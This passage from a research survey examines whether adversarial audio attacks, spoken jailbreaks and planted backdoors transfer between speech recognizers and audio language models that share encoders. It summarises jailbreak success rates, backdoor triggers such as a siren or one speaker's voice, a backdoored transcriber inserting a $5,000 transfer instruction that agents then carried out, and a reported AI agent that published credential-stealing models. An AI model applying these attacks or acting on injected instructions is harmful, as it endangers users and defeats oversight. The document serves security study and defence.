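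A first version of the experiment could use published models. Naver's HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni contains a frozen copy of the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, attached to a different company's language model. Ziv and colleagues have shown that their method works on Qwen2-Audio. Researchers could use it to compute perturbations on Alibaba's copy of the encoder, then try the same altered recordings on Naver's model to test directly whether the attack transfers from one company's model to another's. Audio Flamingo 3, whose encoder NVIDIA fine-tuned separately from Whisper-large-v3, could serve as the more distantly related system, and Granite-Speech as the unrelated one.

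## Experiments on systems with different encoders

Experiments on systems with unrelated encoders provide the comparison group that the studies of related encoders mostly lacked. If an attack transfers as well between these systems as between systems that share an encoder, the shared encoder cannot be the reason it transfers. The results depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks usually fail to make an unrelated recognizer output a chosen sentence, but they sometimes make it output nonsense. Attempts to get an unsafe answer from another company's model often succeed with ordinary, undistorted speech.

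### The same recipe with different weights

*SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognizers, includes an experiment that isolates the effect of a model's weights. The researchers trained several recognizers with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They altered recordings so that one recognizer transcribed them as a phrase the attacker chose, then tried those recordings on the others. In thousands of attempts, no other recognizer produced the phrase.

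They then trained nine more recognizers with the same seed as well, and still nothing transferred. This shows that a common training recipe was not enough for transfer between these recognizers. It is not evidence against transfer between exact copies of an encoder, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can lead to different weights even when the seed is fixed.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, a 2022 paper, identifies them as versions of DeepSpeech2, an older design with a recurrent network, which processes sound one step at a time. In the same year, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause of the poor transfer. Abdullah and colleagues found six factors that affect it:

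- the type of input
- the use of MFCCs, a compact summary of the spectrogram
- the use of a recurrent network
- the type of output
- the size of the vocabulary
- the length of the sequence

Whisper uses neither MFCCs nor a recurrent network, so the early failures may not carry over to it.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) attributed the rarity of transfer in earlier experiments to perturbations that fit one model too closely. It argued that how robust a perturbation is may matter more than how similar the models are. With more robust perturbations, five of ten spoken commands transferred to other recognizers. Ten commands are a small sample, but they show that the earlier finding of no transfer does not hold for every attack.

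### Transfer between separately pretrained models

Stronger evidence of transfer came from models with self-supervised pretraining. These models first learn from recordings without transcripts, for example by predicting hidden parts of the sound, and developers then fine-tune them on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are both trained this way.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, took 85 sentences from audiobooks and assigned each one a different sentence as its target. They computed the perturbations on a wav2vec 2.0 model and a HuBERT model together, and used a third model to help choose the best versions. The perturbations had about a thousandth of the energy of the speech. They then tested the 85 perturbed recordings on 12 other recognizers.

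| Recognizers | Number | Target words reproduced | Original words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two used to compute the attack | 2 | 87–88% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on similar audiobooks | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on other or broader collections | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The third column shows that separately pretrained models can share weaknesses precise enough for an attacker to choose the words in the transcript. These models shared no pretrained weights with the two source models, and some differed from them in size and training objective. The last column shows that garbling a transcript is much easier than controlling it. Even recognizers without self-supervised pretraining got most of the original words wrong.

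To find the cause, Olivier and colleagues ran an ablation comparing wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on 60,000 hours of speech, on 960 hours, or not at all. This time they scored the match with the target sentence letter by letter. Two random sentences match by 15% to 20% on this scale, so only scores above about 20% indicate partial success.

| Attack computed on | Success on separately pretrained models | Success on models without pretraining |
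|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 25–47% | 7–11% |
| Models without pretraining | 2–4% | 19–23% |

All these models have nearly the same design, so design alone does not explain the transfer. Accuracy might explain it, because the models without pretraining made more mistakes on clean speech, with word error rates of 9% to 11%. Olivier and colleagues therefore added two pretrained models that they expected to be no more accurate, since developers had fine-tuned them on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech. Attacks from separately pretrained models still reached 37% to 43% on these two, so low accuracy does not protect a pretrained model.

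Low accuracy seems to make a model a poor source of attacks. Perturbations computed on the two weaker models transferred badly to separately pretrained models. Low accuracy may also partly explain why attacks from models without pretraining failed.

Olivier and colleagues attribute the transfer to self-supervised training, which they argue leads separate models to represent speech in similar ways, so a perturbation that imitates the target sentence in one model also does so in another. They call this pretraining necessary for targeted transfer, but that is too strong as a general rule, given the five commands that transferred in 2021.

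### What copied weights added

The same ablation contains a small test of shared weights. Olivier and colleagues set this test aside because they did not count it as true transfer. Three of their models started from the same pretrained weights and received different amounts of fine-tuning, much as three companies might adopt the same public encoder and train it further.

In the next table, the sources are the two lightly fine-tuned models. The first two targets each had 960 hours of pretraining and 960 hours of fine-tuning, but only one started from the same pretrained weights as the source.

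| Fine-tuning of the source model | Same pretrained weights | Separately pretrained | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 53% | 8% | 4% |
| 10 hours | 64% | 13% | 4% |

Here, attacks failed without common starting weights but had substantial success with them, even though fine-tuning had changed both copies. The weaknesses remained even though the target had many more hours of fine-tuning than the source.

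The advantage of shared pretrained weights was less consistent when the source was the model fine-tuned on 960 hours of audio. Its attacks scored 69% and 43% on the two models with the same pretrained weights, and 45% and 29% on two separately pretrained models. Attacks from a strong source may exploit weaknesses common to the whole family of self-supervised models, so that sharing weights adds less.

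Some of the gap may also come from model size, because the separately pretrained targets were larger than the source, while the targets that shared its weights were the same size. All the models were plain speech recognizers, with no adapter or language model after the encoder. Still, this experiment compares fine-tuned copies with separate encoders more directly than any of the experiments on audio language models.

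### A weak test on three audio-video models

*SoundBreak*, a January 2026 preprint, tested whether perturbations transfer between three models that answer questions about videos with sound: VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2.5-Omni (which has a Whisper-derived encoder) and Qwen3-Omni (which has Alibaba's newer encoder). The researchers computed one perturbation for each model and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong.

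| Attack computed on | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Transfer rates of 1% to 5% are weak evidence that different encoders protect against common failures, because the attack changed only 4% to 10% of answers on the models it was designed for and so had little success to transfer. The attack designed for Qwen3-Omni kept most of its small effect on Qwen2.5-Omni.

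On VideoLLaMA2, the perturbation had about 14 times the energy of the original sound but changed only a tenth of the answers. The models also received the video, which may have been enough to answer many of the questions.

A different, stronger attack in the same study pushed the encoder's output away from its normal value and changed 89% of VideoLLaMA2's answers. The transfer table covers only the weak attack. For the stronger one, the preprint uses cosine similarity to measure how far each perturbation shifted the output of several encoders. A value of 1 means the output still points in its original direction, and lower values mean a larger change. PANN is a separate network for recognizing sounds.

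| Encoder measured | Attack from VideoLLaMA2 | Attack from Qwen2.5-Omni | Attack from Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PANN | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The preprint concludes that encoder attacks are highly specific to one encoder. The figures support this for VideoLLaMA2, whose attack had its largest effect on its own encoder, but not for Qwen3-Omni, whose attack changed VideoLLaMA2's output more than Qwen3-Omni's.

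The preprint's discussion is inconsistent about whether the rows or the columns show the source of the attack. The reading used here is more likely, because PANN appears only as a row. On the opposite reading, Qwen3-Omni's attack had almost the same small effect on all three models, which would not be evidence of specificity either. Cosine similarities from different encoders are also hard to compare, because one encoder's output may normally vary much more than another's.

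The later version of *SoundBreak*, published in July 2026, covers four models and adds simulated room acoustics. It still reports limited transfer across models and encoders.

Both versions report that Whisper failed more than 97% of the time under severe distortion, and they attribute this more to the amount of distortion than to the attack's design. Almost any encoder will fail when noise drowns out speech, so these failures are not evidence of a shared flaw.

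### Two papers that disagree about Whisper

Two 2026 papers on garbled transcripts seem to contradict each other. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) found almost no transfer from wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT to Whisper. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports substantial transfer from Whisper to both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

Xie and colleagues studied an attack on live speech. The attacker hears the beginning of a sentence, a language model predicts how it will continue, and a small network produces noise to play over the next three seconds. At its strongest, the attack raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate from 2% to 36%. White noise of the same energy had almost no effect.

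The researchers then tested the altered recordings on other recognizers. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's error rate from 2% to an average of 11%, and those computed on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to an average of 8%. Whisper-small's error rate barely changed, from about 4% on clean speech to averages between 4.4% and 4.6% under four variants of the attack. One variant was a universal perturbation, which had raised HuBERT's error rate to 8.5%.

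*Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes a different attack, which converts a recording into the internal features of WavLM, a self-supervised encoder. The attack changes those features until Whisper-small makes mistakes, then turns them back into sound with a speech synthesizer. The result sounds like a slightly different rendering of the same sentence. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered speech got 5.5% of the words wrong, while Whisper-small got 75% wrong.

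| | *Hearing the Unspoken* | *Beyond Waveform Robustness* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT | Whisper-small |
| What the attacker knows about the speech | Only what came before the altered passage | The whole recording and its transcript |
| Part of the recording altered | Three seconds | All of it |
| Limit on the change | Noise with a hundredth of the speech's energy | Size of the change to WavLM's features |
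| Word error rate on Whisper | 4–5% (small) | 53% (large) |
| Word error rate on HuBERT | 5–19% | 40% |
| Word error rate on wav2vec 2.0 | 4–12% | 42% |

The direction of transfer may explain some of the disagreement, since Whisper could be harder to attack than wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Xie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage, and its encoder receives the clean speech on both sides of that passage. Whisper also takes a spectrogram as input, while the other two take the raw waveform.

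However, Xie and colleagues did not compute their attack on Whisper itself. Whisper may also resist an attack designed for it, in which case their attack's failure is little evidence of differences between encoders.

Perturbations can sometimes transfer between systems with different encoders. Those that Olivier and colleagues computed on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also garbled the transcripts of four recognizers with no self-supervised pretraining. Three of the four had been trained on only 960 hours of transcribed speech, far less than Whisper, which may be why they were easier to disrupt.

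The size of the change is hard to compare, because a limit on noise energy cannot be converted into a limit on WavLM's features, and a synthesizer can alter a waveform considerably without making the speech sound wrong. The attacker in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also had a much easier task, because they could alter the entire recording and knew everything the speaker said.

The attack method probably matters most. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also tested ordinary attacks that add noise to the waveform, and most of those computed on Whisper-small transferred poorly to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The two papers largely agree that these attacks transfer poorly between Whisper and the self-supervised models in both directions. The exception is an attack that changes the features of speech instead of adding noise.

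WavLM complicates this exception because it has nearly the same design as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and similar pretraining. An attack on WavLM's features may exploit weaknesses that all three models share, even without Whisper's contribution. These shared weaknesses cannot explain the 53% error rate on Whisper-large, which is not a self-supervised model. But Whisper-large has the same general design and similar training data as Whisper-small, which was used to compute the attack.

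Converting the audio to features and back causes little damage by itself. Without the part of the calculation designed to cause transcription errors, Whisper-small's error rate was only 6.6%. A better control for the transfer results would be a random change to the features, as large as the deliberate one. It would show how many errors on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 come from weaknesses they share with Whisper, and how many from speech that is unusual for any recognizer.

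### Spoken jailbreaks need no shared encoder

Jailbreaks can transfer even when every encoder works correctly. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used methods developed for text chatbots to write jailbreaks, then converted them to synthetic speech without otherwise altering the audio.

For the transfer test, the researchers took written prompts that had already worked on Qwen3-Omni and tried them, as text and as speech, on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, on InteractiveOmni and on OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it met the harmful request. The figures below are averages of these harmfulness scores, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

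| Jailbreak method | Written, all four models | Spoken, all four models | Spoken, GPT-4o-audio | Spoken, InteractiveOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP, which uses persuasion | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches for strategies automatically | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Plain harmful requests read aloud scored 0.04 on GPT-4o-audio, so the model did refuse when nobody tried to persuade it. The prompts were selected because they had worked on Qwen3-Omni, so the scores are higher than they would be for untested prompts. Even so, a score of 0.81 on another company's model is far above any score in the transfer tests with unrelated encoders and chosen phrases.

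The shared weakness is probably in the language models. The written prompts transferred without passing through an audio encoder, and the spoken ones mostly transferred slightly less well. Qwen3-Omni and Qwen2.5-Omni have different encoders but come from the same developer, so their language models may have similar safety training. GPT-4o-audio is less likely to share that similarity, which suggests that the weakness is common to models from different companies.

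Chen, Yu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect spoken and written jailbreaks to behave alike. Let P_audio and P_text be the probabilities of an unsafe answer to the spoken and written versions of a prompt. Let δ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the internal vectors that the two versions produce in the later layers of the language model. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they are identical. Then

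|P_audio − P_text| ≤ √(δ/2).

The bound is informative only when δ is below 2, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. For the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers estimated δ at 0.02 for PAP and 0.22 for AutoDAN-Turbo, which limits the gap to 0.10 and 0.33. In a test that attacked the model directly, the actual gaps in harmfulness were 0.09 and 0.25. For ReNeLLM, the estimate was 3.33, so the bound gives no guarantee. ReNeLLM's prompts rely on punctuation and layout, which are lost when they are read aloud.

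These estimates may be too low because the researchers compressed each vector to 15 numbers before comparing the distributions, and compression can hide differences. But the formula does explain why an encoder and adapter that convey the meaning of speech better also let spoken requests expose the language model's weaknesses more fully.

The estimates of δ for InteractiveOmni were above 3 for all three methods, and the model was far less vulnerable to spoken prompts than to written ones. This protection may come from a poorer connection between speech and meaning, which would also make the model less useful.

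### Discrete and continuous encoders

If the encoder strongly influenced jailbreaks, the type of encoder might predict how safe a system is. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *JALMBench* that it does. They tested 12 audio language models on 246 harmful requests and concluded that discrete tokens preserve the text model's safety training better than continuous features do.

Their closest comparison covers three models. The figures are the share of plain harmful requests that produced unsafe answers.

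| Model | Encoder output | Written requests | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | 18.7% | 19.5% or 26.4% |

The paper's discussion and main results give different figures for spoken requests to GLM-4-Voice. With either figure, the gap between written and spoken requests is smaller for Qwen2-Audio, a continuous system, than for GLM-4-Voice, a discrete one. The two continuous systems also differ much more from each other than Qwen2-Audio does from GLM-4-Voice.

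The wider results don't support a simple ranking either. The three discrete systems in the benchmark gave unsafe answers to an average of 24.8% of spoken requests, and the seven continuous systems averaged 25.9%. The continuous systems ranged from 7.3% to 58.9%, so something other than the type of output must account for most of the variation. Peng and colleagues attribute Qwen2-Audio's good result to better training across speech and text.

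Common encoder ancestry does not predict the results any better. Qwen2-Audio and GLM-4-Voice both use encoders derived from Whisper-large-v3, yet GLM-4-Voice gave unsafe answers about three times as often. These per-model failure rates do not show whether the models failed on the same requests.

Spoken versions of PAP, however, produced an unsafe answer to 90.4% of requests on average across the 12 models. The researchers counted a request as a success if any of 40 persuasive versions worked, so the same recording did not necessarily work on every model. The result is still consistent with a weakness in language models that changing the encoder would not remove.

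### Telling the causes apart

Two systems may fail on the same altered recording because they share copied weights, their encoders learned in similar ways, or their language models have the same weakness. The recording may also be difficult for any system, as Eckhardt and Lee's result implies. Any of these causes could explain high transfer between systems with related encoders, as with GRM and AudioHijack.

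In the ablation by Olivier and colleagues, attacks built on the two lightly fine-tuned models succeeded 45 and 51 percentage points more often against the model with the same pretrained weights than against the separately pretrained one. This is substantial evidence that copied weights are a cause of attack transfer. It applies to attacks that aim to produce a chosen sentence, which an attacker needs to plant a hidden command.

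Encoders trained in similar ways can fail in the same way even if they share no weights. A company that replaces wav2vec 2.0 with HuBERT keeps many of the same weaknesses. Measures of concentration leave out this overlap because they count the two as separate encoders. The risk may be lower among encoders that learn from transcripts, as Whisper does, since attacks barely transferred between Olivier and colleagues' models without self-supervised pretraining. But those models were small and inaccurate compared with Whisper, and nobody has shown that the result holds at Whisper's scale.

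Weaknesses in the language model explain jailbreaks better than shared encoders do. Using more varied encoders would do little to stop a persuasive request that every encoder represents correctly.

To separate the encoder's effect from the language model's in a complete product, researchers would need to vary the two components independently and test every combination on the same recordings.

| Pair of systems | Main cause of high transfer |
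|---|---|
| Same encoder, unrelated language models | Copied encoder weights |
| Unrelated encoders, same language model | Weaknesses in the language model |
| Separate encoders with similar training, unrelated language models | Similar training of the encoders |
| Unrelated encoders and language models | Difficult recordings or weaknesses common to most systems |

Transfer in the last group would be the baseline to subtract from transfer in the other three. Building such systems takes little compute, because training a single matrix can be enough to connect a Whisper encoder to a language model.

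## Experiments with encoders altered before release

The attacks described so far exploit unintended weaknesses in the encoder. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an encoder and wait for companies to build products on it. Those products work normally until a sound, called the trigger, activates the backdoor.

A perturbation attack like that of Ziv and colleagues requires a copy of the encoder and a way to add a computed sound to the user's recording. A backdoor requires a way to tamper with the encoder before its release. The attacker might publish altered weights, work for a company that publishes them, or slip bad examples into the training data. An ordinary sound, such as a passing siren, can then trigger the backdoor. The attacker can also design a backdoor to survive when the encoder is reused in other systems, whereas a perturbation transfers only if the next system happens to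 have the same weakness.

Jia, Liu and Gong first demonstrated this kind of attack on image encoders in *BadEncoder* (2021). They planted a backdoor in a pretrained encoder, and classifiers built on it for several different tasks all inherited the backdoor while staying accurate on ordinary images. The attack worked on published encoders from Google and OpenAI, and the defenses the researchers tried were insufficient.

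### Which part of a speech model carries the backdoor

The first systematic study of backdoors in audio language models came four years later. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used a small model that transcribes speech and estimates the speaker's emotion, gender and age. They added a typewriter click to a small share of the training recordings and gave them false labels. After training, the click made the model write a fixed sentence, or report that the speaker was angry, female or 25 years old.

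When the whole model was trained on the poisoned data, the attack succeeded 91% to 99% of the time. It worked with all four encoders tested: WavLM, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper-medium. WavLM was then used to find out which part of the model mattered most. The language model stayed frozen, apart from a small set of added weights.

| What learned from the poisoned data | Transcription attack | Emotion attack |
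|---|---|---|
| Encoder, adapter and added weights | 99% | 99% |
| Encoder only | 96% | 100% |
| Adapter only | 59% | 96% |
| Added weights only | 0% | 50% |
| Adapter and added weights, with a clean encoder | 91% | 93% |

The encoder was the best single place for a backdoor, but a clean encoder did not keep the finished model safe.

The test most relevant to common-mode failure simulated a company that downloads a poisoned encoder, freezes it and trains everything else on clean data. The emotion backdoor survived almost perfectly, at 99.9%, but the transcription backdoor never worked.

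A likely reason for the difference is that any model that recognizes anger has to learn how the encoder represents it. If the click makes the encoder's output resemble that of angry speech, a newly trained adapter will pass the click on as anger. The transcription backdoor may have relied on a signal that only the original adapter could interpret. The researchers had not designed their backdoors to survive a change of adapter, so these failures do not show that designing one to do so is impossible.

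### An encoder built to fail in many products

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) describes an attack designed for encoders that others will reuse. The attacker downloads a public encoder, alters it, and publishes the result without knowing what anyone will build on it. The trigger makes the encoder produce nearly the same output whatever the person is saying, so the rest of the product receives little information about the speech.

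They altered HuBERT and WavLM and trained models for nine tasks on each. The table shows six of the tasks for HuBERT, with a siren as the trigger. The equal error rate is a system's error rate at the setting where it accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine speakers.

| Task and measure | Original encoder, siren | Altered encoder, no siren | Altered encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
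| Transcription, word error rate | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Spotting keywords, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Recognizing what the speaker wants, accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Identifying the speaker, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Recognizing emotion, accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Verifying a speaker's identity, equal error rate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |

The siren hardly affected models built on the original encoder, so noise alone does not explain the failures. Without the siren, the altered encoder transcribed speech exactly as well as the original, so a company that checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The backdoor also worked through the air, with one loudspeaker playing the speech and another playing the siren. The altered encoder's word error rate was then 83%, compared with 25% for the original.

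A siren is a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because real sirens would set off the backdoor. Yun and colleagues therefore tested a trigger made of two sounds, a beep followed by a bark. It produced a word error rate of 82%. Either sound alone, or both in the reverse order, left the rate below 15%, so a tester would have to guess both sounds and their order.

This is the closest published demonstration of one altered encoder disabling many products, but the products were simple speech models, not audio language models. The attack also only stops them from understanding speech, which could be dangerous on an emergency line but does not let the attacker choose what they do.

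### Backdoors that put words in a speaker's mouth

Other studies gave the attacker that control, but they altered whole models, not just encoders. In *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is one person's natural voice, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's recordings or surroundings. The researchers trained speech models to write "I am hacked" whenever a particular actress spoke. The attack worked on 90% of new recordings of her with Whisper-medium and 97% with NVIDIA's Parakeet. With four other actors as targets, Whisper-medium's success rate was 50% to 68%.

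In a second experiment, Whisper-medium altered 93% of the actress's transcripts by adding an instruction to transfer $5,000. The researchers passed the transcripts to unaltered language models that controlled a simulated bank account. Depending on the language model, 48% to 82% of the altered transcripts led to the transfer. A person checking the transcript could see the instruction but could not tell that the actress had never spoken it.

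The encoder seems to play a part here too. Krčo and colleagues tested a second version of Whisper-medium, trained by a simpler method, in which the actress's voice failed to trigger the backdoor on 16 chosen recordings. After they copied one late encoder layer from the main version into it, the voice triggered the backdoor on 12 of the 16. Because the second version already contained a backdoor, the test does not show that an altered encoder would be enough in an otherwise clean model.

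An attacker may not need access to the model. *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can only add examples to the training data. Each trigger is a brief, faint noise that changes one word in the transcript, such as "denied" to "allowed". On English speech, the attack worked 83% to 93% of the time across two sizes of Whisper, Meta's MMS and Microsoft's SpeechT5. Because every poisoned transcript is different, searching the training data for repeated sentences does not find them.

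*Hidden in the Noise* (2025) reports similar attacks through training data on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, with triggers such as an accent, an emotion or background noise. One defense removed the emotion and noise backdoors from Qwen2-Audio but only weakened the accent backdoor.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Most companies fine-tune the encoders they adopt, so a backdoor's danger depends heavily on whether it survives fine-tuning. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does. The next table gives the share of recordings containing the trigger that produced the attacker's chosen output, before and after training on clean data.

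| Study | Model | Clean training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortier and colleagues | WavLM encoder, emotion task | Most layers, same collection | 99.9% | 95% |
| Fortier and colleagues | WavLM encoder, emotion task | All layers, same collection | 99.9% | 19% |
| Krčo and colleagues, two targets | Whisper-medium | Speeches from the European Parliament | 55–66% | 0–2% |
| Krčo and colleagues, two targets | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Speeches from the European Parliament | 42–51% | 19–46% |
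| Nafez and colleagues | Whisper-medium | Clean fine-tuning | 93% | 90% |

The 19% in the second row means the backdoor had almost no effect, because even the clean model mistook other emotions for anger 14% of the time. Training on a different collection of emotional speech also removed the backdoor, but accuracy on the first collection fell to about 22%.

The results conflict most for Whisper-medium, where fine-tuning almost eliminated one backdoor and barely affected another. The difference in triggers may explain this. Clean training data contains many natural voices with correct transcripts, which trains the model to treat all voices alike and would weaken a backdoor triggered by a voice. It contains no examples of an artificial noise, so fine-tuning would do little to change the model's response to one. The amount of fine-tuning may also have differed.

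Yun and colleagues found that their backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning on 10 hours of speech. With at least 80 hours and about 13 times as much training, the word error rate on speech containing the trigger fell below 20%. An attacker who had used more audio to plant the backdoor regained some success when the adopter fine-tuned on 60 hours or less. Removing the parts of the network that responded most to the trigger worked less well, leaving a 37% error rate on triggered speech and doubling the rate on clean speech to 23%.

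Large developers fine-tune on far more than 80 hours, so a backdoor like this one would probably not last in Qwen2-Audio or Audio Flamingo 3. But its partial survival in Qwen2.5-Omni shows that developers cannot assume their own training has removed a backdoor. The risk is greater for companies that freeze the encoder or have little data, and these companies also benefit most from a published encoder.

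### What checksums and signatures can detect

A checksum is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so a developer can check a download against the code the publisher listed. A digital signature also confirms who published the file. Both detect only changes made after publication, so they do not block several of the routes described above.

| What the attacker does | Would a checksum or signature reveal it? |
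|---|---|
| Replaces the publisher's file during download or on a copied site | Yes |
| Publishes an altered encoder as an exact copy of a well-known one | Only if the adopter compares it with the original |
| Publishes an altered encoder as a fine-tuned version | No, because it should differ from the original |
| Alters the weights inside the publishing company | No, because the company signs the altered file |
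| Poisons the data that an honest publisher trains on | No, for the same reason |

Yun and colleagues' attacker takes the third route, which is harder to notice because so many legitimate models are derived from Whisper. Trusted hosting helps against impostors but not against a dishonest employee or poisoned data. A bill of materials can also correctly list the models an encoder was derived from but omit changes somebody made to the weights.

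Copies in a new file format are a partial exception. Their checksums never match the original's, but if the conversion is supposed to leave the weights unchanged, anyone can load both files and compare the weights.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Nobody appears to have reported a poisoned speech encoder in real use as of early December 2026. The closest incidents on Hugging Face involved ordinary malware packaged as AI models.

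In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site had found five malicious language models, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two of the models carried a program for taking over Windows computers, stored after the weights in a place that software running the model does not read (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File*, 2026). A later update made these two models print a command that would unpack and start the program. The other three tried to make AI coding agents download and run a script. Hugging Face has since blocked all five (Dobler, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, 2026).

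This case resembles a planted backdoor in that the publisher supplied the harmful file and activated it later. A checksum would have confirmed both versions as genuine. But the weights did not cause the harm, so the case shows that attackers use model-sharing sites but does not show that they poison encoders.

Impersonation is also common. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a wave of fake models on Hugging Face, one of the most popular of which contained no neural network. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that an AI agent published fake models that stole passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and investigators found no real victims. Loading a model can be risky even without impersonation. *Bugs in Hugging Face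 Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) covers three flaws in Hugging Face's Diffusers library that would have let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

No poisoned encoder is known, but this is only weak evidence that none exist. Security scanners can detect a hidden program or a suspicious command, but a backdoor in an encoder's weights consists of numbers that look like any others.

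### A bigger target with more people checking it

A popular encoder offers an attacker more victims, but more people also examine it. A simple calculation shows how these effects compete. Suppose that n companies adopt a poisoned encoder, that each independently has a 1% chance of finding the backdoor, and that one discovery warns everyone. The expected number of products that stay compromised is

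n × 0.99ⁿ.

This is about 9 for 10 companies and 37 for 100, but only 3 for 500. Beyond about 100 adopters, popularity protects the group.

The protection depends on the companies checking the encoder in different ways. If they all run the same test, and it has a 1% chance of finding the backdoor, 500 companies are no more likely to find it than one, and the expected number of compromised products is 495. Real checks are probably closer to this case, because developers compare encoders on the same few public speech datasets, and a well-made backdoor doesn't change the encoder's scores on them.

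Some backdoors leave traces that wide use would expose. On one collection of clean speech, Krčo and colleagues' altered Whisper-medium made about twice as many errors as the original, and their altered Qwen2.5-Omni 3B output the attacker's phrase for 26% of recordings, although the target was not speaking. Thousands of users would probably notice these failures, but they would be less likely to notice the beep and bark used by Yun and colleagues.

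An attacker can also put a backdoor in a fine-tuned version of Whisper, which anyone can publish. Tampering with OpenAI's own copy would require access to the company or its training data. A fine-tuned version can benefit from the original's reputation while receiving much less scrutiny, and if other developers build on it, the backdoor can spread to products whose makers believe they are using Whisper.

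## Observation: shared errors in ordinary use

Speech systems also misunderstand people when nobody is attacking them. If a shared encoder contributes to these everyday mistakes, products built on it should fail on the same people and recordings more often than products with different encoders. Apparently nobody has tested this directly. Related studies show that even products with no known component in common often fail the same people.

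### Five recognizers with the same weakness

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam et al., 2020) tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft two years before Whisper's release. It used interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, with 2,141 excerpts from each group matched by the speaker's age and gender and by excerpt length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

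All five recognizers made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, got 27% of words wrong for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's got 45% and 23% wrong. The average error rate across the five exceeded 50% on 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers, but on only 1.6% of those from white speakers. Switching to another company's product would often not have helped much.

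Recognizers of that period usually combined an acoustic model, which interprets sounds, with a language model, which predicts likely sequences of words. To find out which caused the gap, the researchers first gave transcripts of the interviews to three public language models. These predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers', so vocabulary and grammar did not explain the gap. The researchers then compared error rates on 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words. The gap remained in all five systems, from 17% for Black speakers and 11% for white speakers at Google to 28% and 12% at Apple.

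Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the gap in error rates came mainly from the acoustic models, probably because companies had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents may explain part of the gap. But error rates also rose with the number of African American Vernacular English features in a person's speech, which supports dialect as an explanation.

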